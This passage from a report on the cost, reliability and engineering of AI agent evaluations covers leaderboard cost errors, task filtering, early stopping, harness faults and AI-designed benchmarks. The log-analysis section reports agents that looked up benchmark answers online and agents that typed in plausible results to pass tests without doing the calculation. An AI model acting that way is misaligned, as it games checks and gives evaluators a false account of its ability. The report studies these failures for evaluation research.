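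The project's maintainers reproduced the error. Since 5 October 2026, a notice on the leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page has warned that some costs are exactly double the correct amount and that the team has not yet recalculated them. Liu did not check the runs on that benchmark or on GAIA. If the error affected only one of the two web agents, the ninefold difference between their costs could be about 4.6-fold or 18-fold, depending on which one. Even at half the listed price, the GAIA run would have cost ten times as much as the higher-scoring alternative.

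Across the runs Liu checked, reported costs exceeded true costs by 36.5%. If the $40,000 total came from the same records and had the same error, the real figure would be about $29,000. Ndzomga's total of $46,000 for 242 runs can't show which figure is right, because Ndzomga co-authored the leaderboard paper and was adding up the leaderboard's own costs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* incorrectly calls Ndzomga's total an independent reproduction.

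Liu also found an error in the scores. On the airline tasks, the grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, for example when the simulated customer signs off. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and quit before that happened, so the grader checked only 51% of its conversations, and the software recorded the rest as failures.

When Liu graded the missing conversations, the general scaffold's accuracy on the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database rose from 30% to 43%, which closed its 13-point gap with the scaffold built for the benchmark. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can also pass by doing nothing, because the correct outcome is an unchanged database. On tasks that required a change to the database, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%, but those extra passes were real, since the required changes appear in the logs.

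Kapoor and colleagues concluded that general scaffolds are much less accurate than specialised ones. The airline tasks no longer support this, but two other benchmarks still do. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini.

The team had caught another fault itself, after spending about $1,000. One scaffold for the airline tasks, taken from the benchmark's official code, included test questions among its worked examples, so the team discarded all the results from that scaffold. Liu's audit took a few days and needed no model calls, because the project had published its logs. This allowed one outsider to correct a leaderboard that a small group could not easily have paid to run.

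### Eight runs instead of one

Most configurations ran only once. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, which made repeating runs to calculate confidence intervals too expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running everything eight times would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. That is more than the smallest grants Open Philanthropy offered for evaluation research.

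Running each agent several times would not make up for a small number of tasks. If an agent solves half of the 50 problems in SWE-bench Verified Mini, its score has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 percentage points either way, and eight runs would remove only part of that uncertainty.

Repeated runs measure how reliable an agent is. In one τ-bench result, an agent succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run, but on only 25% of tasks in all eight runs. That second figure would be 1.7% if the agent had a 60% chance on every task, and 60% if it always passed the same tasks. The agent must therefore be dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, and a single run doesn't show which are which. For a company that wants an agent to handle refunds, reliability may matter more than the average success rate.

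The maintainers have stopped adding new models so that they can study reliability. Another model would have added more single runs, which don't show whether a success would recur. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* links the pause to how noisy published scores are. It also quotes a finding by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues that recent capability gains have brought only small improvements in reliability.

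Because of this choice, the leaderboard is a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 cost to test. An evaluator can put current prices into the formula, but needs a few trial rollouts to learn how many steps a new model takes and how much text it generates.

The results also have gaps that repeating the existing runs would not fill. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses a larger collection of the project's data, with 29,923 rollouts by 54 models. Only nine of those models appear on every benchmark, and many combinations of model and scaffold are missing because agent evaluations are expensive.

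### Agents that train models

Some tests require an agent to do machine-learning research, which adds GPU rental to the cost of tokens. PaperBench gives an agent 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference to replicate from scratch. The agent works for up to 12 hours on a GPU, and another model grades its work against a rubric with 8,316 criteria across the 20 papers.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that one PaperBench evaluation costs about $9,500. With OpenAI's o1, the agent's tokens cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all the papers. Grading adds $1,320, and the GPUs add a few hundred dollars. OpenAI, which made the benchmark, offers a version that doesn't run the agent's code for groups that cannot afford the full test.

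MLE-bench, also from OpenAI, tests an agent on 75 past data-science competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours on a GPU for each. One complete pass, which researchers call a seed, takes 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. Tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview bring the total to about $5,500 per seed. A study comparing six models with three seeds each would cost about $100,000.

These estimates use the prices of models from 2024, and newer models might use fewer or cheaper tokens. GPU time is harder to reduce, because the agent has to wait for its own models to train. On MLE-bench, each pass would still cost $2,700 even if the tokens were free, unless the agent finished early or the evaluator shortened the test.

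## How far the cost of agent evaluation can be cut

A group that cannot afford the $40,000 spent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard could try to reach similar conclusions with fewer rollouts. Researchers have cut the cost of question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 or more, but savings for agents have been much smaller and depend on runs that someone else has already paid for.

### Why 100 questions can replace 14,000

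HELM, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in 2022, tested 30 language models on 42 kinds of task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the total cost at roughly $100,000. Testing one model through an API cost $85 to $10,926, and each open model needed 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours.

The HELM paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), suggested in a footnote that researchers might use its full results to find a much smaller test that still distinguishes between models. In *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), Perlitz and colleagues did this with a method called Flash-HELM. Every model takes a small part of the test, and only those that seem to rank highly take more. On seven models added to HELM later, Flash-HELM produced ranks close to those from the full test with up to 200 times less computing. A 200-fold reduction would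 lower HELM's cost from $100,000 to $500. Some of the saving comes from accepting less precise ranks for weak models, since few people care whether a model ranks 30th or 35th.

Another method, tinyBenchmarks, estimates scores as well as ranks. It cut MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. For a model that scores 70%, an estimate from 100 random questions would typically be off by almost four points. tinyBenchmarks does better by using item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. It estimates a new model's ability from its answers to the chosen questions, and uses that to predict how the model would do on the rest.

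These cuts preserve rankings because many questions don't affect them. If every model answers 40 questions on a 100-question test correctly and no model answers another 30, only the remaining 30 can separate the models. Dropping the other 70 changes the models' scores but not their order. For example, a model that gets 20 of the 30 right and one that gets 15 right score 60% and 55% on the full test, and 67% and 50% on the 30 questions alone.

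Asking fewer questions doesn't always reduce the cost proportionally. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), Smola found that the rank correlation between the number of items in a benchmark and the number of tokens it used was 0.83 in one set of HELM benchmarks but only 0.14 in another. Grading can also cost more than running the test. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical version of HELM, estimates that GPT-4o mini's answers cost at most $39, while the jury of models that graded them cost $766. Testing a cheaper model would save almost nothing in that case.

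### Keeping only the informative tasks

Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to cut than MMLU. tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU 140-fold, but the same reduction would leave a 50-task agent benchmark with less than one task. Each remaining task would still require a long rollout, and a subset of tasks that works well for agents on one scaffold may not work for agents on another.

Agent tasks are also poor substitutes for one another. Ndzomga measured how closely agents' results on one task matched their results on another. The average correlation was only 0.03 on Online Mind2Web, and the highest average for any benchmark was 0.30, on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.0.

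Ndzomga proposed keeping only the tasks that past agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. The information a task's result gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of solving the task. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.21 when *p* is 30% or 70%, and less than 0.05 when *p* is 5%.

The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, shrinking a benchmark by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the saving as 2- to 3.5-fold. To check the results, Ndzomga chose tasks using some agents' records and then used those tasks to rank other agents. Some trials held out every agent that used a particular scaffold. With the best selection method in each kind of trial, rank correlations with the full benchmark were between 0.90 and 0.96. Even in the worst case, the shortened benchmark put 90% of pairs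 of agents in the right order.

Predicting agents' scores was much harder than ranking them. The short tests explained 90% of the variation in agents' full scores, but 65% when the scaffold was new. On Online Mind2Web, the predictions were less accurate than assigning every agent the average score, though the ranking was still good. A filtered benchmark can therefore help someone choose between two agents, but it cannot reliably show whether either has reached a required level of ability.

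The filter also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode had only four, so Ndzomga left it out of the main results. Tasks will move out of this range as models improve, and Ndzomga recommends rerunning the full benchmark after major jumps in ability. Evaluators of the newest models would need those full runs most often.

### Stopping a rollout early

An evaluator can also shorten each rollout. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that took 45 steps to fix a bug but made its only change to the source code at step 23 and spent the rest of the run testing. Someone who knew the correct fix could have stopped the run there and recorded a success. Because a scaffold resends the growing record of the run at every step, stopping at step 23 would save almost three-quarters of the tokens the agent reads, if each step adds the same amount and the provider gives no discount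 for resent text.

EarlyEval uses two small machine-learning models, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. After each step the agent takes, both models make a prediction from features such as how often the agent has edited files, whether it is repeating itself and what errors it has received. If the benchmark has published solutions, the features also include how the agent's work compares with the correct solution. When either prediction passes a chosen confidence threshold, EarlyEval stops the rollout and records the predicted result. The predictors run on an ordinary processor in less than a millisecond, so they add almost nothing to the cost of the evaluation.

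Shi and colleagues trained the predictors on more than 21,000 past rollouts from three benchmarks, each time leaving out the agent they were about to test. On SWE-bench Verified, with a 95% threshold, EarlyEval stopped 35% of rollouts early and predicted 95% of those correctly. It saved 26% of steps, 33% of the tokens read and 29% of the tokens written. Agents' scores changed by 1.1 percentage points on average, and the rank correlation with the full results was 0.991. Lowering the threshold to 75% saved 63% of steps but raised the average error to 4.1 points.

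In June 2026, one pass through SWE-bench Verified with a leading model cost between $715 and $935, according to figures that Shi and colleagues took from a public leaderboard. If the same savings applied, early stopping would save roughly $200 to $300 per pass. That would help a team that tests an agent dozens of times while building it, but each pass would still cost hundreds of dollars.

The success predictor again did worse on new scaffolds. On a command-line benchmark, it was right 83% of the time when the model was new to it, but only 69% when the scaffold was new. On Toolathlon, a test of tool use, its confidence never reached the threshold chosen for stopping a rollout, so all the savings came from stopping rollouts that were predicted to fail.

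Recording a predicted failure early can lower an agent's score but never raise it, which biases the results. The leading agents on Toolathlon lost between 1.2 and 2.2 points, compared with an average of 0.9. An unusually capable agent may recover from a position where earlier agents always failed, but EarlyEval would record that rollout as a failure. The method is therefore risky for tests of dangerous abilities, where the main concern is often what the strongest agent can do. Shi and colleagues recommend it for development and advise evaluators to run agents to completion for final scores.

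Evaluators could combine early stopping with Ndzomga's filter. If the best savings from the two methods multiplied, the cost would fall about fivefold. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because the filter keeps the tasks whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

### What repeats cannot fix

A smaller test also gives a less certain score. If an agent solves 60% of 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points either side of that score. With 25 tasks, it extends about 19 points either side.

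Repeating tasks reduces only the part of this error that comes from the agent's inconsistency. To see how much this helps, suppose half the variance of a single result comes from some tasks being harder for the agent than others, and half from luck on each run.

| Design | Rollouts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, once each | 50 | ±13.6 points |
| 50 tasks, eight times each | 400 | ±10.2 points |
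| 50 tasks, repeated without limit | Unlimited | ±9.6 points |
| 400 tasks, once each | 400 | ±4.8 points |

Running 400 different tasks once each gives a confidence interval less than half as wide as running 50 tasks eight times each, but experts would have to write another 350 tasks.

Comparing two agents is easier than measuring either one's performance if both attempt the same tasks. A sample that happens to contain too many hard tasks lowers both scores, so much of the error cancels in the difference between them. This is another reason rankings are more stable than scores, though some errors can still affect the rankings.

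### More tasks or more scaffolds

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Michael Hardy and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Illinois studied what limits agent rankings. They used 22 benchmarks: the nine on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult agent tasks. Their method comes from generalizability theory, which educational researchers use to separate differences between test-takers from the effects of particular questions or examiners.

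If every model attempts *t* tasks on each of *s* scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/*t* + σ²(model × scaffold)/*s* + σ²(residual)/(*ts*)]

The first variance measures how much the models differ consistently across tasks and scaffolds. The model × task variance measures how much their relative performance changes from task to task, and the model × scaffold variance measures the same across scaffolds. The residual includes luck on individual runs and effects specific to one combination of model, task and scaffold. The formula omits differences in task difficulty that affect every model equally because they don't change the models' ranking.

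A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking contains no error. As the number of tasks grows, reliability approaches

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold)/*s*]

Adding tasks doesn't shrink the model × scaffold term. If a scaffold suits one company's models, running it on thousands more tasks will only measure that advantage more precisely.

Hardy and colleagues estimated this ceiling for each of the leaderboard's benchmarks, which had been run with two or three scaffolds each. The results for six of them were:

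| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability now | With unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

The benchmark with the most tasks in this table ranks models least reliably, and the one with the fewest ranks them most reliably. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097 on any of the benchmarks. The result for Online Mind2Web fits the earlier comparison, in which Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 on one scaffold and lost to it on the other.

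These low figures apply to rankings of models. A buyer choosing a complete system, including its scaffold, wants to measure the scaffold's effect too. Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems on the same nine benchmarks. A company choosing an agent can therefore trust the rankings more than a researcher comparing the underlying models can.

An invented example shows how much the design can matter. Suppose the model, model × task and model × scaffold variances are all 1, and the residual is 3.29, the value that Hardy's statistical model assumes. An evaluator can afford 48 rollouts per model. With 48 tasks on one scaffold, the reliability is

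1 / (1 + 1/48 + 1/1 + 3.29/48) = 0.48

With 12 tasks on each of four scaffolds, it is

1 / (1 + 1/12 + 1/4 + 3.29/48) = 0.71

Using four scaffolds with the same number of rollouts cuts the largest source of error to a quarter. Unlimited tasks on the single scaffold would raise the test's reliability only to 0.50. If abilities and errors both follow a bell curve, a test with a reliability of 0.48 ranks two randomly chosen models correctly about 74% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.71 does so about 82% of the time.

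This calculation assumes that every model attempts the same tasks on every scaffold, that all rollouts cost the same, and that the scaffolds are a fair sample of the ones people might use. It also leaves out the work of setting up a new scaffold, which someone has to connect to the benchmark and debug. A group with API credits but no engineer may be unable to use the better design.

### Where the 83% saving comes from

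Evaluators who want to rank models across many kinds of work can also spread their tasks over several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues projected that, for the same number of tasks, reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. They estimated the variance between models at about 0.61. With one benchmark, advantages that a model has only on that benchmark, or only with a particular scaffold on it, add an estimated 0.57 of error variance. With nine, these advantages partly cancel, and the figure falls to about 0.06.

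The full set of runs cost more than $47,000 at the leaderboard's listed prices. They project that an even spread of tasks would achieve similar reliability for about $19,000. If a reliability of about 0.71 is acceptable, 14 tasks per benchmark would be enough and would cost $8,144, which is 83% less than the full set. Liu's audit found that some of the listed prices are double the true cost, so the dollar amounts are probably too high. The percentage would change only if the errors were concentrated in particular benchmarks.

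Hardy and colleagues also tested smaller sets of tasks directly by drawing 500 random samples from the existing results. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the saving was 82% and the average rank correlation with the full results was 0.932. The same model came first in 83% of samples, and models moved by about four places on average. With 30 tasks, the correlation rose to 0.976 and the same model came first in 99% of samples, but the saving fell to 63%. These figures measure how well a small sample reproduces the full leaderboard, including any mistakes in it.

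The projected saving depends heavily on CORE-Bench Hard, which separates models unusually well. Without it, reliability on the remaining benchmarks falls below about 0.67, so the cheaper design could not reach its target. The scaffold estimates are also uncertain because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between model rankings from different scaffolds was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

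Pooling benchmarks also has a set-up cost that the formula leaves out, and it produces only a ranking. Hardy and colleagues found that the leaderboard's data could not support reliable absolute scores, because a change of tasks or scaffold can raise or lower every model's result. A developer that promises to act when a model reaches a certain score needs that score to be reliable, so the 83% saving wouldn't help it.

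### Reusing published runs

All the agent studies in this section used rollouts that other people had already paid for. Hardy's main analysis took eight hours on an Apple M1 Max, a chip found in laptops. Research on how to evaluate agents can therefore be very cheap, as long as someone publishes the result of every task and, for methods such as EarlyEval, a record of every step.

Many evaluators publish only an overall score, so anyone who wants to study the runs has to repeat them. Every Eval Ever, a project of the research group EvalEval Coalition, offers a common format for sharing detailed results. Its software converts records from several popular evaluation tools and checks that they follow the format. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the project's public collection has results from dozens of contributors.

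That article, which promotes the project, claims that using each expensive run twice would save more money than every compression technique combined. It gives no calculation, and the claim is doubtful for agents. Using every run twice would halve the cost per use, while Ndzomga's filter alone can cut costs by more than half. But sharing runs preserves all the tasks and lets other researchers find errors.

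A new model has no past runs for evaluators to share. Ndzomga put the median cost of testing one agent on the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800, so an 83% saving would reduce it to about $140. The evaluator could compare the new model with older models' published scores, but only if the tasks, scaffolds and spending limits were the same. If the new model needs a better scaffold or a larger token budget to perform at its best, the evaluator must also pay to rerun the older models under the new conditions.

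## The engineering behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and Epoch AI's benchmarks

An evaluator who can afford the tokens still needs software to run the test, called a harness. The harness prepares a computer for each task, starts the agent, enforces the time limit and sends the result to the grader, whereas a scaffold operates only one agent. A short script was enough for the hundred chemistry questions, but Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single agent benchmark could take a person-week before they built the harness behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

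### From an empty computer to a grade

In the test of a chemist's computing work, the harness starts each rollout by creating an isolated environment. This is a disposable computer, real or simulated, with the instrument data and software the task needs and nothing left over from earlier rollouts. Tests of hacking need much stricter isolation because a mistake could affect real targets.

Environments can stop working after a benchmark's release. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, which its makers reviewed and tried to exploit before publishing them. Within months, its public issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 tasks needed repair, some for several reasons. In about 12 of them, a software package, website or other outside service had changed. About eight gave the agent or the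 grader too little memory, disk space or time. In about 16, the instructions didn't match what the grader checked. One grader, for example, required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention.

An agent that encounters one of these faults fails the task, and the score doesn't show that the task caused the failure. After the repairs, some scores rose by more than 10 points, but the ranking of the 19 agents tested changed little.

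The next step is to connect the scaffold to the leaderboard's harness, which accepts any scaffold that provides one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. Adapting a scaffold is still difficult, because many work only with particular models and need software that conflicts with the older versions a benchmark requires. Kapoor and colleagues therefore kept the two sets of software in separate environments. They also had to choose between freezing software versions, which keeps results comparable, and updating them to support new models. A related obstacle, described in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), is that each benchmark has its own set of actions, scoring and assumptions about the computer it runs on.

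Running a benchmark one task at a time can take weeks. The Princeton team cut this to hours by using hundreds of rented virtual machines at once. It found no existing system for doing this, so it wrote its own to create the machines, assign GPUs, copy back the logs and then delete everything to stop the rental charges.

Running many agents at once can exceed a provider's limit on requests per minute, and if the scaffold doesn't retry or report the problem, the harness records a wrong answer. Delays on busy machines also make it hard to measure how long an agent takes, which matters when tasks have time limits. On the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed rollouts had run out of time. When they extended the limit, a 20-point gap between two scaffolds running GPT-5.4 disappeared. A slow connection could therefore lower a score on this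 benchmark even if the model were capable of the task.

The evaluator also has to decide which failures count. In *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer systems, the harness retries without recording a score if something fails before the agent starts. Every later failure counts, including damage the agent does to its own environment, because otherwise an agent could get a second attempt by breaking its machine. The drawback is that a provider outage during a rollout would apparently count against the agent too.

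### When the provider is at fault

Some problems with model providers are obvious because the software stops working. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed an option for specifying where a model should stop writing, which broke several scaffolds. The Princeton team also relied on LiteLLM, a library that translates requests into each provider's format. LiteLLM recognised OpenAI's reasoning models by a naming pattern that GPT-5 didn't fit, so nobody could set GPT-5's reasoning effort through it until the library changed.

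Other changes produce no error message. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day the new version was released and kept the old name. An evaluator who ran the same code before and after the switch would have tested two different models. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other providers, could by default send one request to a copy of a model stored at 8-bit precision and the next to a 4-bit copy. Lower precision saves memory but can change the answers.

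Researchers at Epoch AI, writing in its newsletter, call bugs and instability at API providers the biggest source of evaluation errors. They tested several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, using different providers and averaging four runs. Every model's score depended on who served it. They traced the differences to faults such as these:

| Fault | How it shows in the results |
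|---|---|
| The provider rejects requests above its rate limit | Missing answers, which count as wrong |
| The output limit is lower than advertised | Answers that break off early |
| The provider returns an empty response | A wrong answer with no text to inspect |
| The model repeats itself until it reaches the limit | A very long response that never finishes |
| The reasoning setting doesn't reach the model | The same performance at low, medium and high effort |

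The researchers retried failed requests up to three times and marked those that still failed as wrong. Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it publishes a score, so the experiment shows what a less careful evaluator might report. Providers also served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the older Qwen3. Evaluators most want quick results for new models, so a small group may have to choose between publishing early and waiting for providers to fix their bugs. The developer's own API could serve as a reference, but it often offers weaker data protection, a problem for benchmarks with private questions.

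Even a working provider may offer several interfaces to the same model. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and OpenAI's widely copied format. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. These are the developers' own figures, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their agents used OpenAI's older interface, so their results may understate what OpenAI's models could do.

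Epoch AI's researchers found that the scaffold had the largest effect on performance. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. By comparison, changing the prompt and temperature on GPQA-Diamond moved the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss between 74% and 80%, which is within the range expected by chance on 198 questions. A standard scaffold makes models easier to compare, while a leading commercial product such as Claude Code better shows what a model can do at its best. Evaluators who want both kinds of result have to set up and maintain both scaffolds.

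A provider can also block part of a test. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) tests agents on speeding up the software that trains and runs AI models. Anthropic's API stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 10 of the 20 tasks with a warning that the request might violate its safety policy. The published averages for Claude cover only the other 10, so they aren't directly comparable with those of models that attempted all 20.

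### What the logs showed

A harness also saves a log of each rollout, including the model's messages, its use of tools and any errors. The leaderboard's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, far more than the team could read. The team used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches logs for behaviour that a researcher has described. GPT-5 examined 1,634 rollouts from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench Hard. People checked samples of the flagged cases, including some from τ-bench, and found that between 87% and 100% were correct. They didn't measure how many cases it missed.

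Agents often ran into obstacles such as a crashing browser or a missing software package. These appeared in 40% of failed rollouts and 11% of successful ones on CORE-Bench Hard, and in 44% and 28% on SciCode. The gap was much wider on AssistantBench, at 56% and 2%, but the search there flagged only rollouts that ended without a final answer, so few successful rollouts could have been flagged.

Many of these agents might have failed anyway. To find out, the team would have had to remove the obstacle and restart each rollout from the point of failure, which it couldn't afford. Still, the results suggest that the software around the model causes some of the failures that the leaderboard counts as a lack of ability.

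The logs also showed successes that agents hadn't earned. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. On SciCode and CORE-Bench Hard, some agents typed in plausible results to pass the tests without doing the calculation. The leaked test questions in the airline scaffold were also discovered through the logs, after the team had finished its runs. Nobody looking only at the final scores would have noticed the leak, because a leak just raises them.

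Failures with the same score also differed in severity. One airline agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. An agent that did nothing could have scored the same zero, although a real airline would much prefer it.

Logs can be wrong. To check an airline task, the grader performs the correct actions in the same software the agent used, and the software adds them to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of these, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed it performing the full solution. Anyone who trained a model on these records would be training it partly on the grader's solutions.

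Liu found another error in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's software lets evaluators rescore old rollouts with a newer grader. For four files, the software failed to detect the mode the agent had run in and rebuilt the environment without some of the tools. It printed warnings about individual calls but still gave final scores, which were 59 to 82 points too low.

Liu thinks that reviewing any one component would probably not have caught these errors, because each component worked sensibly by itself and the errors came from how they fitted together. One proposed remedy, reporting the share of rollouts that the grader scored, takes almost no effort and would have immediately shown that the leaderboard was grading only half of its general scaffold's airline conversations.

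### Epoch AI's move to Inspect

A small group can avoid some of this work by using a shared framework. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes how the organisation rebuilt its system about three months after launching a public database of benchmark results. It adopted Inspect, an open-source framework from the British government, and based its tests on Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks that volunteers have adapted to the framework.

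Inspect records the prompt, response and score for every question and displays them in a viewer that outsiders can use. Epoch AI's own system also linked each result to the exact version of the code that produced it, so if someone later found a bug in a grader, the staff could identify which scores it affected. The staff expected to be able to add many new models on the day they were released.

The change still required what Epoch AI called significant engineering investments. A framework also doesn't remove faults on the provider's side, which Epoch AI's researchers were still describing after the change. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues rated Inspect's support for parallel runs and log analysis as limited, though they were comparing it with their own harness.

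Another risk of adopting someone else's harness is that its makers may stop maintaining it. The Princeton team wrote in 2025 that it planned to maintain and improve the leaderboard over the next two years. According to Liu, the leaderboard's code repository was archived in July 2026, so a group that uses the harness now may have to keep up with changes at the providers by itself.

### How many people it takes

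In these accounts, neither the Princeton team nor Epoch AI says how many hours it spent, and author counts are a poor guide to hours worked. The leaderboard's paper has 31 authors, the Terminal-Bench repair paper has four, and Liu worked alone. The figures below are therefore rough estimates, which assume that a group adds an existing benchmark to an existing framework and keeps it current for a year.

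| Work | Basis | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Set up one benchmark | Kapoor and colleagues' figure of a person-week | 5 |
| Adapt two scaffolds | Assumed week for each | 10 |
| Run trials, read logs and repeat faulty runs | Assumed two weeks | 10 |
| **First evaluation** | | **25** |
| Add 20 new models | Assumed two days for each | 40 |
| Repair 28 tasks | Number of repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, at an assumed day for each | 28 |
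| **One year of upkeep** | | **68** |

At the specialist rate of $100 an hour assumed earlier, labour would cost $20,000 for the first evaluation and $54,400 for a year of upkeep. Running one agent through the whole leaderboard costs a median of about $800, so in a small study the engineer could easily cost more than the tokens. A doctoral student would be cheaper, but would also be learning on the job.

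In a working year of 220 days, upkeep would take about a third of one person's time. Nine benchmarks would need nearly three people if the work grew in proportion, or perhaps two if the work of connecting new models could be shared across benchmarks. Writing a system for parallel machines from scratch could add several months. A university lab can find one capable engineer for five weeks more easily than it can keep two for years.

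### How much of this work AI can do

Language models already do much of the log reading, and they can also help find broken tasks. In the workflow Buchanan and colleagues used on Terminal-Bench, one agent collects evidence about a task, another looks for faults, and a third runs the reference solution and challenges the diagnosis. Compared with the final list of 28 repaired tasks, the workflow had a precision of 57% and a recall of 71%. That corresponds to flagging about 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair, and missing eight. Its true performance may be worse, because the workflow helped produce the list. It could still save reviewers a lot of time, but they would have to reject about 15 false alarms and find the faults it missed some other way.

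AI can also write test questions cheaply. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) had a model play a worker in a given occupation and write requests that would save that worker time. The model first tried to write a request that would save at least 90% of the time on a task. A stronger model checked that the request was realistic and contained enough information to answer. If the request failed, the first model tried again with a smaller saving. Producing at least 50 requests for each of 43 occupations cost less than $1,000.

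Wan and colleagues compared this with GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, which they estimate cost at least $500,000 to produce. Their calculation uses 30 tasks per occupation, five reviewers per task and 109 minutes per review. That comes to about 12,000 hours, or $566,296 at the average wage for each occupation. OpenAI didn't report how long it took to review the tasks, so the 109 minutes is the time people took to judge a model's answer. The estimate leaves out the time spent writing the tasks. Wan and colleagues have low-to-medium confidence in it and consider it a likely lower bound.

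The cheaper test can't fully replace GDPval. Its rankings of models had an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval's, so it would put roughly three-quarters of model pairs in the same order. Wan and colleagues also concede that GDPval has better data. GDPval's tasks require finished work, such as a legal brief, and can test agents with tools, while their requests are for chatbots. AI has made it much cheaper to write questions like the hundred on chemistry, but this study didn't attempt to build the environments and graders that the hundred agent tasks would need.

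In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI more of the work by asking nine models to design a short test that would reproduce the results of 14 established benchmarks in coding, office work and reasoning. Each model had three hours, $100 for its own inference and $100 for trial runs. It had to submit at least 100 questions with working graders. It could see results from only six of the benchmarks and four of the 13 models its test would later rank.

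The best test, designed by xAI's Grok 4.7, ranked about 75% of model pairs in the same order as the established benchmarks. Guessing would get 50%, and no test could exceed 91%, because the benchmarks sometimes disagree. Zhang and colleagues also made a simpler test by drawing 120 questions at random from 16 public sources they had chosen. It got 68% of pairs right, and only four of the eight AI-designed tests that finished did better on the same models. Each AI designer had only one attempt, so the results are weak evidence about which one designs the best tests.

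The AI-designed tests were much worse at reproducing actual scores. On a scale where 100 means exact agreement and a test that gives every model the same score gets zero, the best reached 23. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, since the benchmarks' own scores differ, but several tests also had serious design faults:

- The ninth test, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, used up its $120 budget after producing only 20 of the 39 scores it needed.
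- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote spreadsheet tasks on which 46 of 96 responses reached the length limit without giving a final answer. These tasks helped to separate the models, but partly by measuring which ones could finish in time.
- Grok 4.7 gave six of its 20 office-work questions 94% of the weight, and three leading models all scored 100%. Weighting the questions equally would have raised its overall agreement score from 22 to 37 without making its ranking noticeably worse.
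- DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote questions that contained their own answers. One asked for a count of letters and also supplied the text that the model should return.

A person who read the questions and a few responses could have caught most of these faults in an afternoon. The designers caught some themselves. GPT-6 Astra found that its grader was deducting a point for a statistic not requested in the question, and corrected the question. Grok 4.7's test cost $8.63 to run on all 13 models, compared with more than $100 for the tests by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

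These designers worked inside a system that people had built for them. It already connected to the models, tracked spending and distinguished infrastructure failures from wrong answers. The designers also started with published scores from benchmarks that someone had already run in full. Neither Zhang's study nor Wan's measures how much time AI could save in building and maintaining the harness, where the Princeton team and Epoch AI reported some of their hardest engineering.

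## METR's time-horizon measurements and their human baselines

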